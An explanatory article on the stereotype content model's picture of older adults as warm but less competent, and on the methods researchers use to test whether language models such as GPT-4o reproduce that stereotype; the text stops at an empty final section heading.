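# The warm-but-less-competent stereotype of older adults in text written by language models

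## The stereotype of older people as warm but incompetent

In many countries, people tend to see older adults (aged 60 or over, unless a study sets another limit) as kind but not very capable. Psychologists study this belief with the stereotype content model, the theory that stereotypes of groups vary mainly in warmth and competence. Since 2024, researchers have also used it to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write about older adults in the same way. Some argue that such text does harm, drawing on stereotype embodiment theory, Becca Levy's theory that people absorb beliefs about old age and later apply them to themselves.

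A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and writes by choosing likely continuations. It learns those probabilities from enormous amounts of existing text, so it is liable to repeat what people habitually write about old age.

For *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, Hong and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o in February 2025 to describe the personality of a person of a given age. They collected 100 answers for each age from 10 to 90, in steps of ten. One sentence from the answers for ages 60 to 90 reads: "Priorities might shift toward valuing relationships and experiences over material possessions or career ambitions."

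The sentence is friendly in tone, and plenty of 75-year-olds would probably agree with it. Yet Hong and Choi list it as a typical example of low-competence text about older people, and only the fading career ambition could justify that label. They also list a very similar sentence among the low-competence examples for ages 30 to 50, so GPT-4o does not write this only about older people.

To judge whether anything is wrong with the sentence, we can ask four questions. Does GPT-4o write such things more often about older people than about younger ones? Is the tool that counts them accurate? Is the sentence a fair description of many people past retirement? Does an unfair description harm its readers? A yes to any one of these does not settle the others, and all of them depend on what the warm-but-incompetent stereotype is and how well psychologists have established it among people.

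### Two dimensions, four combinations

Much of the earlier research followed the psychologist Gordon Allport in treating prejudice as plain antipathy, in which people think badly of a group in every respect. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, thought that this missed a great deal. They reasoned that someone who meets a stranger wants to know what the stranger intends (warmth) and whether the stranger can carry it out (competence). Because these are separate judgements, people can rate a group high on one and low on the other without feeling any contradiction. The paper describes the stereotype of the elderly as "nice but dotty".

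Each combination of warmth and competence is associated with its own emotion. The examples below are those Fiske and colleagues gave for the United States. They describe how Americans thought the groups were commonly seen, not what the groups are like. The last column adds predictions from the BIAS map, a later extension of the theory.

| Warmth | Competence | Example groups | Emotion | Predicted behaviour |
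|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives | Pity | Active help, together with neglect |
| High | High | One's own group, close allies | Admiration | Active help and willing association |
| Low | High | Rich people, Asians, Jews, feminists | Envy | Association when convenient, attack in bad times |
| Low | Low | Welfare recipients, poor people | Contempt | Attack and neglect |

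In the first of their main studies, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on five-point scales. The words for competence were competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent, and those for warmth were tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere. Raters were told to set aside their own beliefs and report how American society views each group. This gave them less reason to lie out of politeness, but it also means the ratings measure each group's reputation, which the raters may not have agreed with.

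Fiske and colleagues also tried to explain why a group gets its reputation. They claim that perceived status (good jobs, money and education) predicts perceived competence, and that perceived competition predicts low warmth. A group is seen as competing when its gains look like losses for "people like me".

Observers infer a group's character from its position in society. They treat the quality of its members' jobs as evidence of their ability, which makes the arrangement look deserved. They have no reason to suspect the motives of a group that doesn't compete for anything. Others lose little by calling its members warm, and the praise rewards those members for staying where they are. The ratings matched the theory's predictions, though Fiske and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite pattern was conceivable, since people might console themselves by thinking that the successful are merely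 lucky or cheats.

Ratings of real groups cannot show whether status shapes reputation or the reverse, since the two have had a long time to influence each other. Experiments with invented groups are somewhat better for this. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, describe one in which students read about a fictitious immigrant group whose status and competitiveness the experimenters varied. The low-status, uncompetitive group drew the most pity, as the theory predicted. The results for admiration and envy also matched the theory, but the low-status, competitive group did not draw more contempt than the others, as it should have.

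### Why older people fall among the pitied

On this account, older people are seen as less competent because retirement takes away the job that gave them status, and as warm because they no longer compete for anyone else's job.

In *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005), American raters gave "elderly people" 2.63 out of 5 for competence, against an average of 3.10 across all groups, and 3.78 for warmth, against an average of 3.18. Almost none of the roughly two dozen groups were rated warmer. Raters placed older people low on status (2.43) and fairly low on competitiveness (2.50). The strongest emotion towards them was pity (3.23), with some admiration (2.68) and virtually no contempt or envy.

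The stereotype also appears outside the West, including in places with a Confucian tradition of respect for elders. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske had college students rate older people in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Israel, where they took one Jewish and one Arab sample. In all seven samples, the students rated older people higher on warmth than on competence, with averages of 3.49 and 2.53. The combined averages for Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea were almost identical, at 3.51 and 2.54. In every sample, older people also scored above the local average for warmth and below the local average for competence.

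This result is consistent, but it comes from students, so it shows how young, educated people think their societies see the old. The proposed explanation is an existing historical argument about modernisation. According to this argument, longer lives led societies to institutionalise retirement, new technology devalued experience, the young moved away, and literacy meant that societies no longer relied on older people to remember things. This may well be right, but ratings collected at a single time cannot test it.

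### The experiment with George

The same paper reports an experiment on how people judge an older man who fits the stereotype or defies it. Fifty-five Princeton undergraduates read about George, a 71-year-old retired plumber who plays golf and keeps busy with his grandchildren. Some read only this. Others also read that George had begun to have memory problems, had spent half an hour looking for his keys, and had needed his wife to tell him where they were. The rest read that George prides himself on his perfect memory, and that he had spent half an hour looking for his keys but eventually remembered where they were. Everyone then rated him from 1 to 9 on competence and on three words describing warmth.

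Students rated George warmest when he was described as forgetful (7.47), compared with 6.85 when he had a good memory and 6.59 when the description didn't mention his memory. The overall difference in warmth was significant (F(2,52) = 3.93, p < .03). Ratings of his competence did not differ reliably between versions. Cuddy and colleagues concluded that older people who behave incompetently seem warmer but no less competent, and that the stereotype of their incompetence resists change.

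Eleven years later Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2016), in a corrigendum to *This Old Stereotype*, corrected part of the analysis. The means and the overall test stayed as they were. What changed were the two comparisons between pairs of versions:

| Comparison of warmth ratings | Printed in 2005 | Corrected in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful George against George with the good memory | t(35) = 5.03, p < .01 | t(35) = 1.79, p = .08 |
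| Forgetful George against George with no memory information | t(34) = 11.14, p < .01 | t(34) = 3.29, p < .01 |

The corrigendum adds that the conclusions stand, which seems generous, because the comparison that matters most for the claim, between an incompetent man and a competent one, fell below the usual threshold for significance. There is also no sign that competence made George seem less warm, since the version with the good memory scored slightly higher on warmth than the version with no information. The 2008 chapter by Cuddy, Fiske and Glick nonetheless reports that positive information about his competence lowered his warmth, which is true only in comparison with the forgetful George.

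The flat competence ratings are weak evidence too. With about 18 students per version and a single competence item, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The man who was supposed to have a perfect memory also lost his keys for half an hour, so he may not have seemed very competent. An unpublished study mentioned in the paper had a clearer manipulation and the same null result, which helps a little. Overall, the experiment gives modest support to the idea that forgetfulness makes an old man more endearing, but the evidence for the stereotype itself comes from the surveys.

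### Help, neglect and two kinds of ageism

In *The BIAS Map* (BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) asked how people treat the groups they pity. They distinguish active behaviour, which takes directed effort, from passive behaviour, which takes little, and either can benefit or harm a group. Active behaviour depends on how warm a group seems, because a judgement about someone's intentions seems to call for a response. People help groups they think are warm and attack groups they think are cold. Passive behaviour depends on how competent a group seems. People associate with groups that seem to have something to offer and overlook groups that do not.

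Older people are rated high on warmth and low on competence, so others are predicted to both help and neglect them. For example, someone may carry an old man's shopping but never ask his opinion.

The main survey behind this was a telephone poll of 571 American adults, each of whom rated four groups from a list of 20. In their 2008 chapter, Cuddy and colleagues report that, across the groups, pity correlated at .51 with active help and at .65 with passive harm (exclusion and demeaning treatment). However, the survey measured how respondents thought Americans treat these groups, not observed behaviour. For evidence of observed behaviour, Cuddy, Norton and Fiske cite an analysis of taped medical interviews in which physicians were less respectful towards patients over 65 than towards younger ones, and gave them less detailed information.

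Researchers distinguish between hostile and benevolent ageism. Hostile ageism is open resentment, contempt or exclusion of older people. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the view that older people are a burden, or that they occupy resources that ought to pass to the young. Benevolent ageism is kindness that assumes older people need help or protection. Typical signs are unrequested help and decisions made on an older person's behalf. The same person can show both kinds of ageism. Benevolent ageism clearly belongs with the pitying attitudes, but it is not fully separate from hostile ageism, because the BIAS map predicts that pity also leads to neglect, which is a way of excluding people.

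### Dividing warmth and competence

"Competence" covers rather a lot in these surveys. Of the five words in the 2002 study, "competent" and "intelligent" concern skill, while "confident", "independent" and "competitive" are closer to drive. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, proposed splitting both dimensions and tested the split on 1,808 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States. The version with four parts fitted the data well, and so did the version with two. The split gives the following parts:

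- **Ability** is skill, knowledge and intelligence.
- **Assertiveness** is ambition, confidence and drive.
- **Sociability** is friendliness and the readiness to form connections with others.
- **Morality** is honesty, fairness and loyalty.

The first two make up competence and the last two make up warmth. Researchers use these names differently. Abele and colleagues call the ability part "competence" and the sociability part "warmth", while many psychologists use "agency" for the whole competence dimension. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick object to this use of "agency" because agency is about taking action, and a person can have a skill without using it. Given their distinction, it is best to use "agency" for what a person does in a text, such as setting goals and making decisions, and "assertiveness" for words that describe a trait.

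One reservation about the evidence is that the cross-cultural work on warmth and morality used people's judgements of themselves, as noted in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, an article that divides gender stereotypes in a similar way. But the article also reports that several studies have found competence to be separate from agency, so the idea of a split does not depend on one dataset.

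The division matters for the sentence from GPT-4o, which contains nothing about skill. An old man who knows everything about his trade and has no further plans for it is high on ability and low on assertiveness, and a single competence score would hide the difference. If the sentence expresses a stereotype of incompetence, it can only do so through assertiveness, and a reader who takes "incompetent" to mean "unable to do things" will deny that it is an example. Among people, the stereotype seems to include both parts. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske cite one study in which raters judged older people less ambitious than younger ones, and another in which they judged them less intellectually competent. A language model that described older people as less ambitious but not less able would therefore reproduce only one part of the stereotype.

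Warmth divides in a similar way. The stock figure of the honest recluse is high on morality and low on sociability.

### Which older people, and in which part of life?

The surveys ask about "elderly people", but it is unclear whom the raters picture. Studies that let people sort older adults into their own groups have found between three and twelve types, according to *A Social Psychological Perspective on the Stigmatization of Older Adults* (2006), a chapter in a volume from the US National Research Council. The "perfect grandmother" is kind, serene and trustworthy. The "elder statesman" is intelligent and competent, but also aggressive and intolerant. Other types include a cheerful "golden ager", a curmudgeon and a severely impaired type. Students who sorted photographs tended to match people aged 55 to 64 with positive types and people aged 75 and over with negative ones.

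Only the grandmother fits the warm-but-incompetent pattern. The elder statesman belongs with the envied groups, if anywhere.

Vauclair, Esteves and colleagues (2024) make this point most strongly in *Diversity in Old Age*. They asked people to list the kinds of older people they could think of, then had participants in the United States, Germany, Japan, Lebanon and Portugal rate 19 of these subgroups. The subgroups were rated low, medium or high on both warmth and competence, and none fit the mixed stereotype by being clearly high on one and low on the other. The results still supported the part of the theory about social position, since higher status was associated with competence and greater threat with low warmth.

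The mix of warmth and incompetence may result from raters averaging over very different people. Vauclair and colleagues suspect something similar, citing their earlier finding that people over 70 drew both pity and admiration. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske had found the same two emotions but explained them differently, arguing that people pity the old and also admire them as survivors. The data do not settle which explanation is right. Ratings of "elderly people" are still the right human benchmark for text generated from an age alone. Hong and Choi, for example, gave GPT-4o only an age, so the model had to rely on some general picture of old people. The same ratings are a poor benchmark for text about a more specific person, such as a retired judge.

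The stereotype also varies between and within areas of life, which a single score for "competence at 75" does not capture. Sojib and colleagues note that beliefs about age differ across work, family, health and finances. Cuddy and colleagues' 2008 chapter cites studies in which people rated older employees as less competent at job tasks than at dealing with other people.

### Other accounts of what stereotypes contain

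Some psychologists doubt that warmth and competence are as separate as the theory requires. In *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, Sayans-Jiménez, Cuadrado and colleagues (2017) observe that ratings of competence, morality and sociability tend to rise and fall together. The usual explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a group rates it higher on everything. Sayans-Jiménez and colleagues instead propose treating what the ratings have in common as a real quantity, the rater's overall evaluation of the group, and estimating it alongside the specific dimensions. They tested such models on three samples of about 300 people each.

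Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, however, cite work by Charles Judd and colleagues in which warmth and competence correlate negatively, especially when people compare groups and feel some pressure not to describe any group as all bad. Both findings can be true. If both are, whether a mixed stereotype shows up depends partly on how researchers ask the question, and asking people to compare old and young directly would make it more likely to appear.

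A more direct rival is the ABC model, which Alex Koch and colleagues published in 2016. As Hong and Choi describe it, the letters stand for agency, beliefs and communion. Agency and communion correspond closely to competence and warmth, and the new dimension, beliefs, runs from conservative to progressive. This dimension looks more important for older people than for most groups, because "old-fashioned" and "set in their ways" are among the most common things people think about them, and neither phrase is obviously about warmth or competence. GPT-4o similarly described older people as showing "stubbornness due to deeply ingrained habits and beliefs". On Koch's model this would probably count as a remark about beliefs, but Hong and Choi, who had only two dimensions, list it as an example of low warmth.

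## How warmth and competence are measured in generated text

Survey respondents rate a group's warmth and competence directly, but generated text contains no such ratings, so researchers have to derive them. They mostly do this by converting sentences into numbers and comparing them with sentences of known meaning, counting words from prepared lists, comparing how often certain kinds of words appear for different groups, or giving the model a questionnaire instead of analyzing ordinary text. These methods come from general research on stereotypes, and all of them have some trouble with text about old age.

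### Scoring sentences by their embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, so that similar sentences get similar numbers. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, used embeddings to give any sentence a score for warmth and a score for competence. Their method has five steps:

1. Take adjectives that psychologists have already labelled as high or low on warmth or competence, such as "friendly" or "stupid".
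2. Put them into a template: "These people are always [ADJECTIVE]", or a longer version with one adjective for each dimension.
3. Convert each sentence into an embedding. Fraser and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a language model that turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers.
4. Reduce the 1,024 numbers to 10 with partial least squares, a statistical technique that looks for the combinations of numbers most closely related to the labels.
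5. Find the directions in which the numbers move as the adjectives go from cold to warm and from incompetent to competent. The scores of a new sentence are its positions along those directions.

Hong and Choi applied the method to GPT-4o's descriptions of different ages. They describe the last two steps as a single partial least squares regression from the embedding to scores between −1 and 1.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, x and y, and the training sentences came out like this (the numbers are invented):

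| "These people are always ..." | x | y | Warmth label | Competence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart and friendly | 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| stupid and friendly | 1 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| smart and cruel | −1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| stupid and cruel | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two formulas reproduce all the labels: warmth = (x + y) / 4 and competence = (x − y) / 2. If a new sentence, "They treasure time with their grandchildren", has the embedding (1.4, 1.8), its warmth is 0.8 and its competence is −0.2. If changing "grandchildren" to "colleagues" moves the embedding to (1.8, 1.4), warmth stays at 0.8 but competence rises to +0.2. Neither sentence is about anyone's competence, but the method scores every sentence on both dimensions, so the competence score depends on what the sentence's topic resembles.

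When Fraser and colleagues used template sentences with one adjective each, they found that the embeddings for warmth and competence were negatively correlated. A tool with that flaw would tend to score warm sentences lower on competence, and so could produce the warm-but-incompetent pattern by itself. To correct this, they also trained on a longer template with pairs of adjectives, such as "smart and friendly". Hong and Choi used both templates as well.

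### Counting words from a dictionary

Warmth and competence in text can be measured by counting words associated with each, and these counts can be checked by hand. For *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) began with 341 words from earlier studies of stereotypes, each with a label such as "high ability" or "low morality". When they asked 201 Americans to describe 20 social groups in their own words, these seed words covered only 20% of the answers. They then added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and antonyms. The resulting 28 dictionaries contain 14,449 words and covered 77% of the same answers, and 84% in a later check.

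Researchers use the dictionaries by counting how many words in a text belong to each list. The main assumption, that a word means the same thing in the text as in the list, often fails. WordNet gives "deceive" as one meaning of "play", so "play" sometimes counted as a negative morality word when Hong and Choi analysed GPT-4o's descriptions. The descriptions of ten-year-olds contained 269 negative morality words, compared with at most 39 for any other age, partly because they often mentioned play. Passages about children learning right from wrong added to the total.

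This error was easy to spot because nobody expects GPT-4o to call ten-year-olds wicked. An error that made 80-year-olds look unassertive would be much harder to spot because it would look like a finding. Nicolas and colleagues' seed words could easily cause such an error. They include "independent" and "active" for high assertiveness and "dependent" and "inactive" for low assertiveness, so a remark that someone is dependent on a carer would count as a sign of low assertiveness.

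Counting words also ignores context. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a sentence about people who are "poorly educated" scored as competent because it contains "educated". In the crowd-written stereotypes they tested, 63% of sentences had no competence word and 60% had no warmth word.

The choice of words to count can also affect the result. Hong and Choi left out words that appeared at more than six of the nine ages, since these were probably stock phrases. But this also removes other vocabulary that the ages share, so the remaining counts may exaggerate the differences between them.

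Nicolas and colleagues validated their dictionaries for explicit descriptions of people. If an old woman in a story waits while her son decides where she will live, there may be no trait word to count. Some researchers who study stories have a language model code the characters' actions instead.

### Comparing groups with odds ratios

Raw counts are hard to compare when one group has more text than another. An odds ratio avoids this problem by comparing a category's share of the trait words in each group. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) applied odds ratios to short messages about energy policy that three language models wrote for readers of a given age and gender. Islam drew up 12 word lists for age, including warmth, coldness, competence, incompetence and frailty.

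Let a be the number of warmth words in the messages for seniors and A the number of words there from all the trait lists together. Let b and B be the same counts for everyone else. The odds ratio is then

OR = [(a + s) / (A − a + s)] ÷ [(b + s) / (B − b + s)]

where s is a small constant, usually 1, that prevents division by zero when a category never occurs. A result above 1 means that the category takes up more of the seniors' trait words, and a result near 1 means no difference.

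Suppose the messages for seniors contain 20 warmth words among 100 trait words, and the other messages contain 12 among 300. With s = 1, the odds are 21/81 = 0.259 for seniors and 13/289 = 0.045 for everyone else, so the odds ratio is about 5.8. This does not mean that seniors got 5.8 times as many warmth words. The shares are 20% and 4%, a factor of five. When two shares differ, their odds ratio lies further from 1 than the plain ratio of the shares does. (Anyone reusing the formula should know that Islam's own worked example, for the word "driven", has a slip: the formula gives 2.93 there, while the paper prints 2.47.)

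The number is also imprecise. For these counts, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8 to 12. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every word as independent, and a message that starts kindly will usually continue kindly. In the simpler of Islam's two tests, each model wrote only 16 messages, four per age group. Islam acknowledges that ratios are unstable in such a small sample and used whole categories instead of single words for that reason.

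The odds ratio for warmth can be high even when the text contains no extra warmth words. If the seniors' messages kept their 20 warmth words but lost half of their other 80 trait words, the ratio would rise from 5.8 to 11.4. These messages were also written to older people, not about them, so a word like "caring" may set a friendly tone without describing the reader.

### Giving the model a questionnaire

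Researchers can also give the model the psychologists' survey. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked models to rate a group from 1 to 5 on words such as "sincere" and "capable", to select the most fitting word from a list, and to supply their own keywords. They also asked 97 people similar questions. They studied groups defined by gender and sexuality, but the difficulties they ran into would also affect a study of age.

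Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in pilot tests, so Ostrow and Lopez switched off the models' safety settings. The models also tended to refuse to rate groups on negative words, so their final word lists contained only positive ones. The models rated groups more politely than people did. Their ratings stayed between 3 and 4, while average human ratings ran from about 2 to 4. The models still ranked the groups in a similar order to people, more so for competence than for warmth, so comparing groups is safer than interpreting a single score.

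A questionnaire is a poor substitute for examining the text a model writes, because the prompt asks how society views a group and explicitly sets aside the respondent's own beliefs. A model that answers "warm but not very competent" for older people would be right, since that is what the surveys found. The answer would show that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that it uses it when someone asks for a story or a birthday speech. When Ostrow and Lopez had the same models write descriptions and stories, the groups' order on competence roughly followed the survey, but the overall results were less consistent with the human answers, and the text favoured warmth for most groups.

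### How well the embedding scores match human judgement

Embedding scores are the most thoroughly tested of the methods that work on text. Fraser and colleagues rated 235 adjectives by repeatedly picking the strongest and weakest examples from small sets of words. They then compared their ratings with the embedding scores for adjectives not used in training. The rank correlations were 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence. Correlations between the three researchers' own ratings were similar, ranging from 0.83 to 0.92.

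The tool also worked on slightly harder sentences. It classified 96% of negated sentences correctly ("These people are never friendly"), compared with 8% for a baseline that averaged single-word embeddings. When sentences contained one adjective for each dimension and varied in grammar, the tool got both dimensions right 79% of the time.

These are good results, but the people who built the tool also did the ratings, and the test sentences closely resembled its training sentences. A more realistic test used stereotypes that crowd-workers had written about 22 groups, with about 54 sentences per group. The tool placed 82% of the groups in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted, compared with 45% for word counting. Only one of the 22 labels, "grandfather", referred to older people. The test also averaged scores over each group's sentences. Averaging reduces random errors, but if the tool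 makes the same error whenever a sentence touches on old age, averaging more sentences won't remove it.

A later, less encouraging test appears in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024), which used a variant of the tool to score ten occupations on six narrower dimensions, including ability and assertiveness, and compared the scores with survey ratings. For assertiveness, the correlation was only 0.53, even when the input was adjectives listed by the same people who gave the ratings. With only ten occupations, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

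People rated farmers the least assertive of the ten occupations, apparently because they took "assertive" to mean pushy. But the tool ranked farmers second most assertive, because people had also called them "hard-working" and "strong". If the tool's measure of assertiveness differs this much from what people mean by the word, a low score for an 80-year-old is difficult to interpret.

### Does the scoring model have its own associations with age?

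RoBERTa, like GPT-4o, was trained on human text. If that text links old age with incompetence, the word "older" could lower a sentence's competence score regardless of the rest of the sentence. The tool would then detect the stereotype in text that doesn't contain it.

Sentence-embedding models, which researchers use to measure stereotypes in text, can contain stereotypes themselves. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) looked up the words that SBERT, another model of this type, associates most closely with the names of 87 social groups. The warmth and competence of these words correlated weakly with the stereotypes that people hold, at 0.12 for warmth and 0.18 for competence.

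Fraser and colleagues removed or masked the group's name before scoring so that it would not affect the scores. Hong and Choi report no such step. At least some of GPT-4o's sentences name the age group, such as one that begins "some older individuals might exhibit stubbornness". How much this affected the scores is unknown.

Masking solves only part of the problem, because topics also reveal age. Fraser and colleagues found something similar with women. Twitter users often called women beautiful, and the tool gave these sentences high competence scores. Fraser and colleagues suspected a bias in the embedding model, though they noted that people also tend to think attractive people are more competent.

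Fraser and colleagues also analyzed tweets about older adults. They collected sentences about "the elderly", "old people", "old folks" and "senior citizens", masked these labels, and looked for dense clusters of sentences with similar warmth and competence scores. For every label, one cluster was low on competence and fairly low on warmth, and it consisted largely of statements about hardship, especially COVID-19. Typical tweets said that older people were most likely to die, or that senior citizens could not afford their medical bills. Fraser and colleagues took this as evidence that the pandemic had strengthened the image of older people as frail. That may be true, but being unable to pay a medical bill does not make someone cold or incompetent, and the low scores seem to reflect the bad news in the tweets.

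The embedding method measures only warmth and competence. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 groups and sorted the answers into 14 dimensions, one of which was health. The 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the answers, while warmth and competence alone covered 54% to 63%. A dictionary can count a remark about illness under health without changing the competence score, but the embedding method has to score it on warmth and competence. Remarks about health are presumably more common in text about 80-year-olds than in text about 30-year-olds, so this error would not cancel out when comparing the two ages.

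### Is preferring family to career a sign of low competence?

Even an unbiased tool needs a sensible definition of what it measures. Hong and Choi class GPT-4o's sentence about fading career ambitions as low competence, and they do the same with a remark that many older people have learned to take a more "laid-back attitude".

The case for this classification is that assertiveness is part of competence, so a model that repeatedly describes older people as losing ambition reproduces part of the human stereotype.

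In the stereotype content model, competence means being able to act on one's intentions. A woman who gives up a promotion to spend more time with her sister has changed her intentions, but there is no reason to think she has become worse at carrying them out. Her decision about her own life is a clear case of agency, and we would hardly call a 35-year-old incompetent for making the same one.

On balance, such sentences should be labeled low in career ambition, and perhaps in assertiveness. Calling them "low competence" suggests a claim about skill or intelligence that GPT-4o's text does not contain. If a large part of a competence gap comes from sentences like these, the gap may be real but misleadingly labeled.

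### Less competent, or less about competence?

Two descriptions can differ in how competent a person seems, or in how much of the description is about competence. Nicolas and Caliskan call these direction and representativeness. Direction measures whether the words about a dimension are low or high, on a scale from −1 to 1. Representativeness is the share of all the words that concern the dimension, whether low or high, and runs from 0 to 1. The distinction comes from Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's surveys of 1,470 people in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*. For example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similar in both warmth and competence, but in free descriptions they mostly mention nurses' warmth and doctors' competence.

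Here is how this could play out with age, again with invented numbers:

| | Text about a 30-year-old | Text about an 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| All trait words | 100 | 100 |
| High-competence words | 45 | 18 |
| Low-competence words | 5 | 2 |
| Direction: (high − low) / (high + low) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Representativeness: (high + low) / all | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The 80-year-old comes across as exactly as competent as the 30-year-old whenever competence comes up. It just comes up less often.

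An average embedding score mixes how often the text discusses competence with how competent it makes the person sound. Suppose half of the sentences about a 30-year-old are about competence and score 0.8, while the rest are about other things and score 0. The average is 0.40. If only a fifth of the sentences about an 80-year-old are about competence, and those also score 0.8, the average falls to 0.16. A researcher would see a large drop in competence even though no sentence described the older person as less able. The odds ratio for competence words has the same weakness, unless the researcher also reports the ratio for incompetence words.

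In language models, the direction of a stereotype (whether it is high or low in warmth or competence) is largely separate from its representativeness (how much of the description concerns that dimension). Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 for the characteristics that Americans associate with 87 groups. Direction explained about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. With SBERT, the figures were 4% and 3%. GPT-3.5 associated engineers and musicians with equally high competence, for instance, but produced more competence words for engineers. When the researchers used surnames instead of group names, direction explained more of the variation in GPT-3.5, at 37% for warmth and 27% for competence.

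Models also seem to resemble people more closely in what they talk about than in whether they give praise or blame. In their taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan compared models with people on how often each dimension came up and on its average direction, across all groups. The correlations were about 0.94 to 0.96 for frequency but only 0.56 to 0.60 for direction. The weaker match on direction cannot be explained entirely by safety training making chatbots more complimentary. The two chatbots in the study were positive overall, while the third model, a version of Llama 3 without that training, was neutral overall and matched people's directions no better.

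A gap in representativeness can still be a stereotype. If a model rarely mentions what older people are good at, readers may conclude that older people are good at little. This stereotype is different from calling them incompetent, and deleting insults would not fix it.

### What a sound validation would need

Hong and Choi report no human ratings of GPT-4o's sentences, so any claim of agreement relies on what Fraser and colleagues found for adjectives, which are a quite different kind of text. Researchers could close this gap fairly easily by sampling a few hundred generated sentences, spread evenly over the ages, and asking people to rate them separately for ability, assertiveness, sociability and morality. Raters should be free to answer that a sentence is not about a dimension, because otherwise they would have to give scores without any basis, as the tool does. They should include older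 adults, who may have their own view of whether a relaxed attitude to work is a failing.

Raters should not see the age of the person described. People hold the stereotype too, and a rater who knows that a sentence is about an 80-year-old may read more frailty into it. Sentences about grandchildren or retirement will still hint at the age, so it would help to ask raters afterwards to guess it and check whether their guesses predict their scores.

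Validation should check whether the tool's scores show the same gap between older and younger people as human ratings do. Studies of age rely on this gap, and a tool's scores could correlate highly with human ratings across all sentences while being slightly too low for every sentence about an 80-year-old.

Some checks need no raters. A researcher can score "She is 30 and spends most mornings in her garden", change 30 to 80, and score it again. Any difference comes from the scoring model. The same method works for topics, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether someone is visiting a grandchild or a colleague, or recovering from a hip operation or a football injury. If these changes shift the scores by about as much as the gap between ages in the generated text, that gap is not good evidence about GPT-4o. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model that does equally well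 on the adjective test would also help, since a real difference in the text should not depend on the choice of embedding model.

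## The case that language models reproduce the stereotype

Several research teams argue that language models describe older people much as people in the surveys viewed them. The models learn from human text, which contains the stereotype, so they probably reproduce at least some of it. The teams test this with audits, in which they send a model many controlled prompts and compare its outputs across groups. If a researcher changes only the age in a prompt and the model describes a less capable person, the difference must come from what the model associates with that age.

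### 900 descriptions from GPT-4o

The main evidence is the study by Hong and Choi, who gave GPT-4o the prompt "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person". They chose the wording after pilot tests because it did not try to elicit bias but still produced coherent answers. The prompt mentions no job, illness or grandchild, so anything of that kind in the answers comes from the model. They collected 100 answers for each of nine ages, using settings that let the answers vary.

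They first measured how similar the ages were to each other. They averaged the sentence embeddings of each answer and compared the ages by cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Then they scored every sentence for warmth and competence from −1 to 1. The ages fell into three clusters:

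| Ages | Similarity within the cluster | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.58 | Lowest | Relatively high |
| 30, 40 and 50 | 0.21 to 0.53 | Highest at 40 (0.242) | Highest at 30 (0.402), then fairly stable |
| 60, 70, 80 and 90 | 0.35 to 0.53 between 60 and the rest, 0.73 to 0.90 among the rest | Slightly below the peak | Falls steadily from 60 |

GPT-4o's descriptions were generally positive on both warmth and competence, and those of older people credited them with resilience and "a wealth of knowledge and wisdom". The decline with age was mostly in drive. In a separate word count, positive words for assertiveness became much rarer at older ages, while words for ability did not.

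Those who accept this case find it troubling because the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers by age. A filter for toxic language would pass each of these answers, and a reader would have no particular reason to object to any single sentence.

### Warmth peaks at 40

Hong and Choi conclude that GPT-4o portrays people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger groups. The claim about warmth is true only in comparison with 10- and 20-year-olds. Average warmth scores peaked at age 40 and then fell slightly. In a conference abstract about the same study, Hong and Choi report the lower competence but don't mention warmth.

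This weakens the claim, but less than it may seem to, because the human stereotype does not require older people to be warmer than everyone else. In the American surveys, older people scored above the average group on warmth and below it on competence, but the other groups were ones such as the rich and the poor, not 40-year-olds. Friendly text that portrays older people as less competent fits that description reasonably well. The typical 80-year-old in GPT-4o's text is both warmer and less competent than a 20-year-old.

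Compared with a 40-year-old, however, GPT-4o describes older people as less competent but not warmer. The survey raters put older people below the midpoint of the competence scale, whereas GPT-4o's descriptions of them stayed generally positive. The model's stereotype is therefore milder than the human one and mostly concerns competence.

### Do the statistics hold up?

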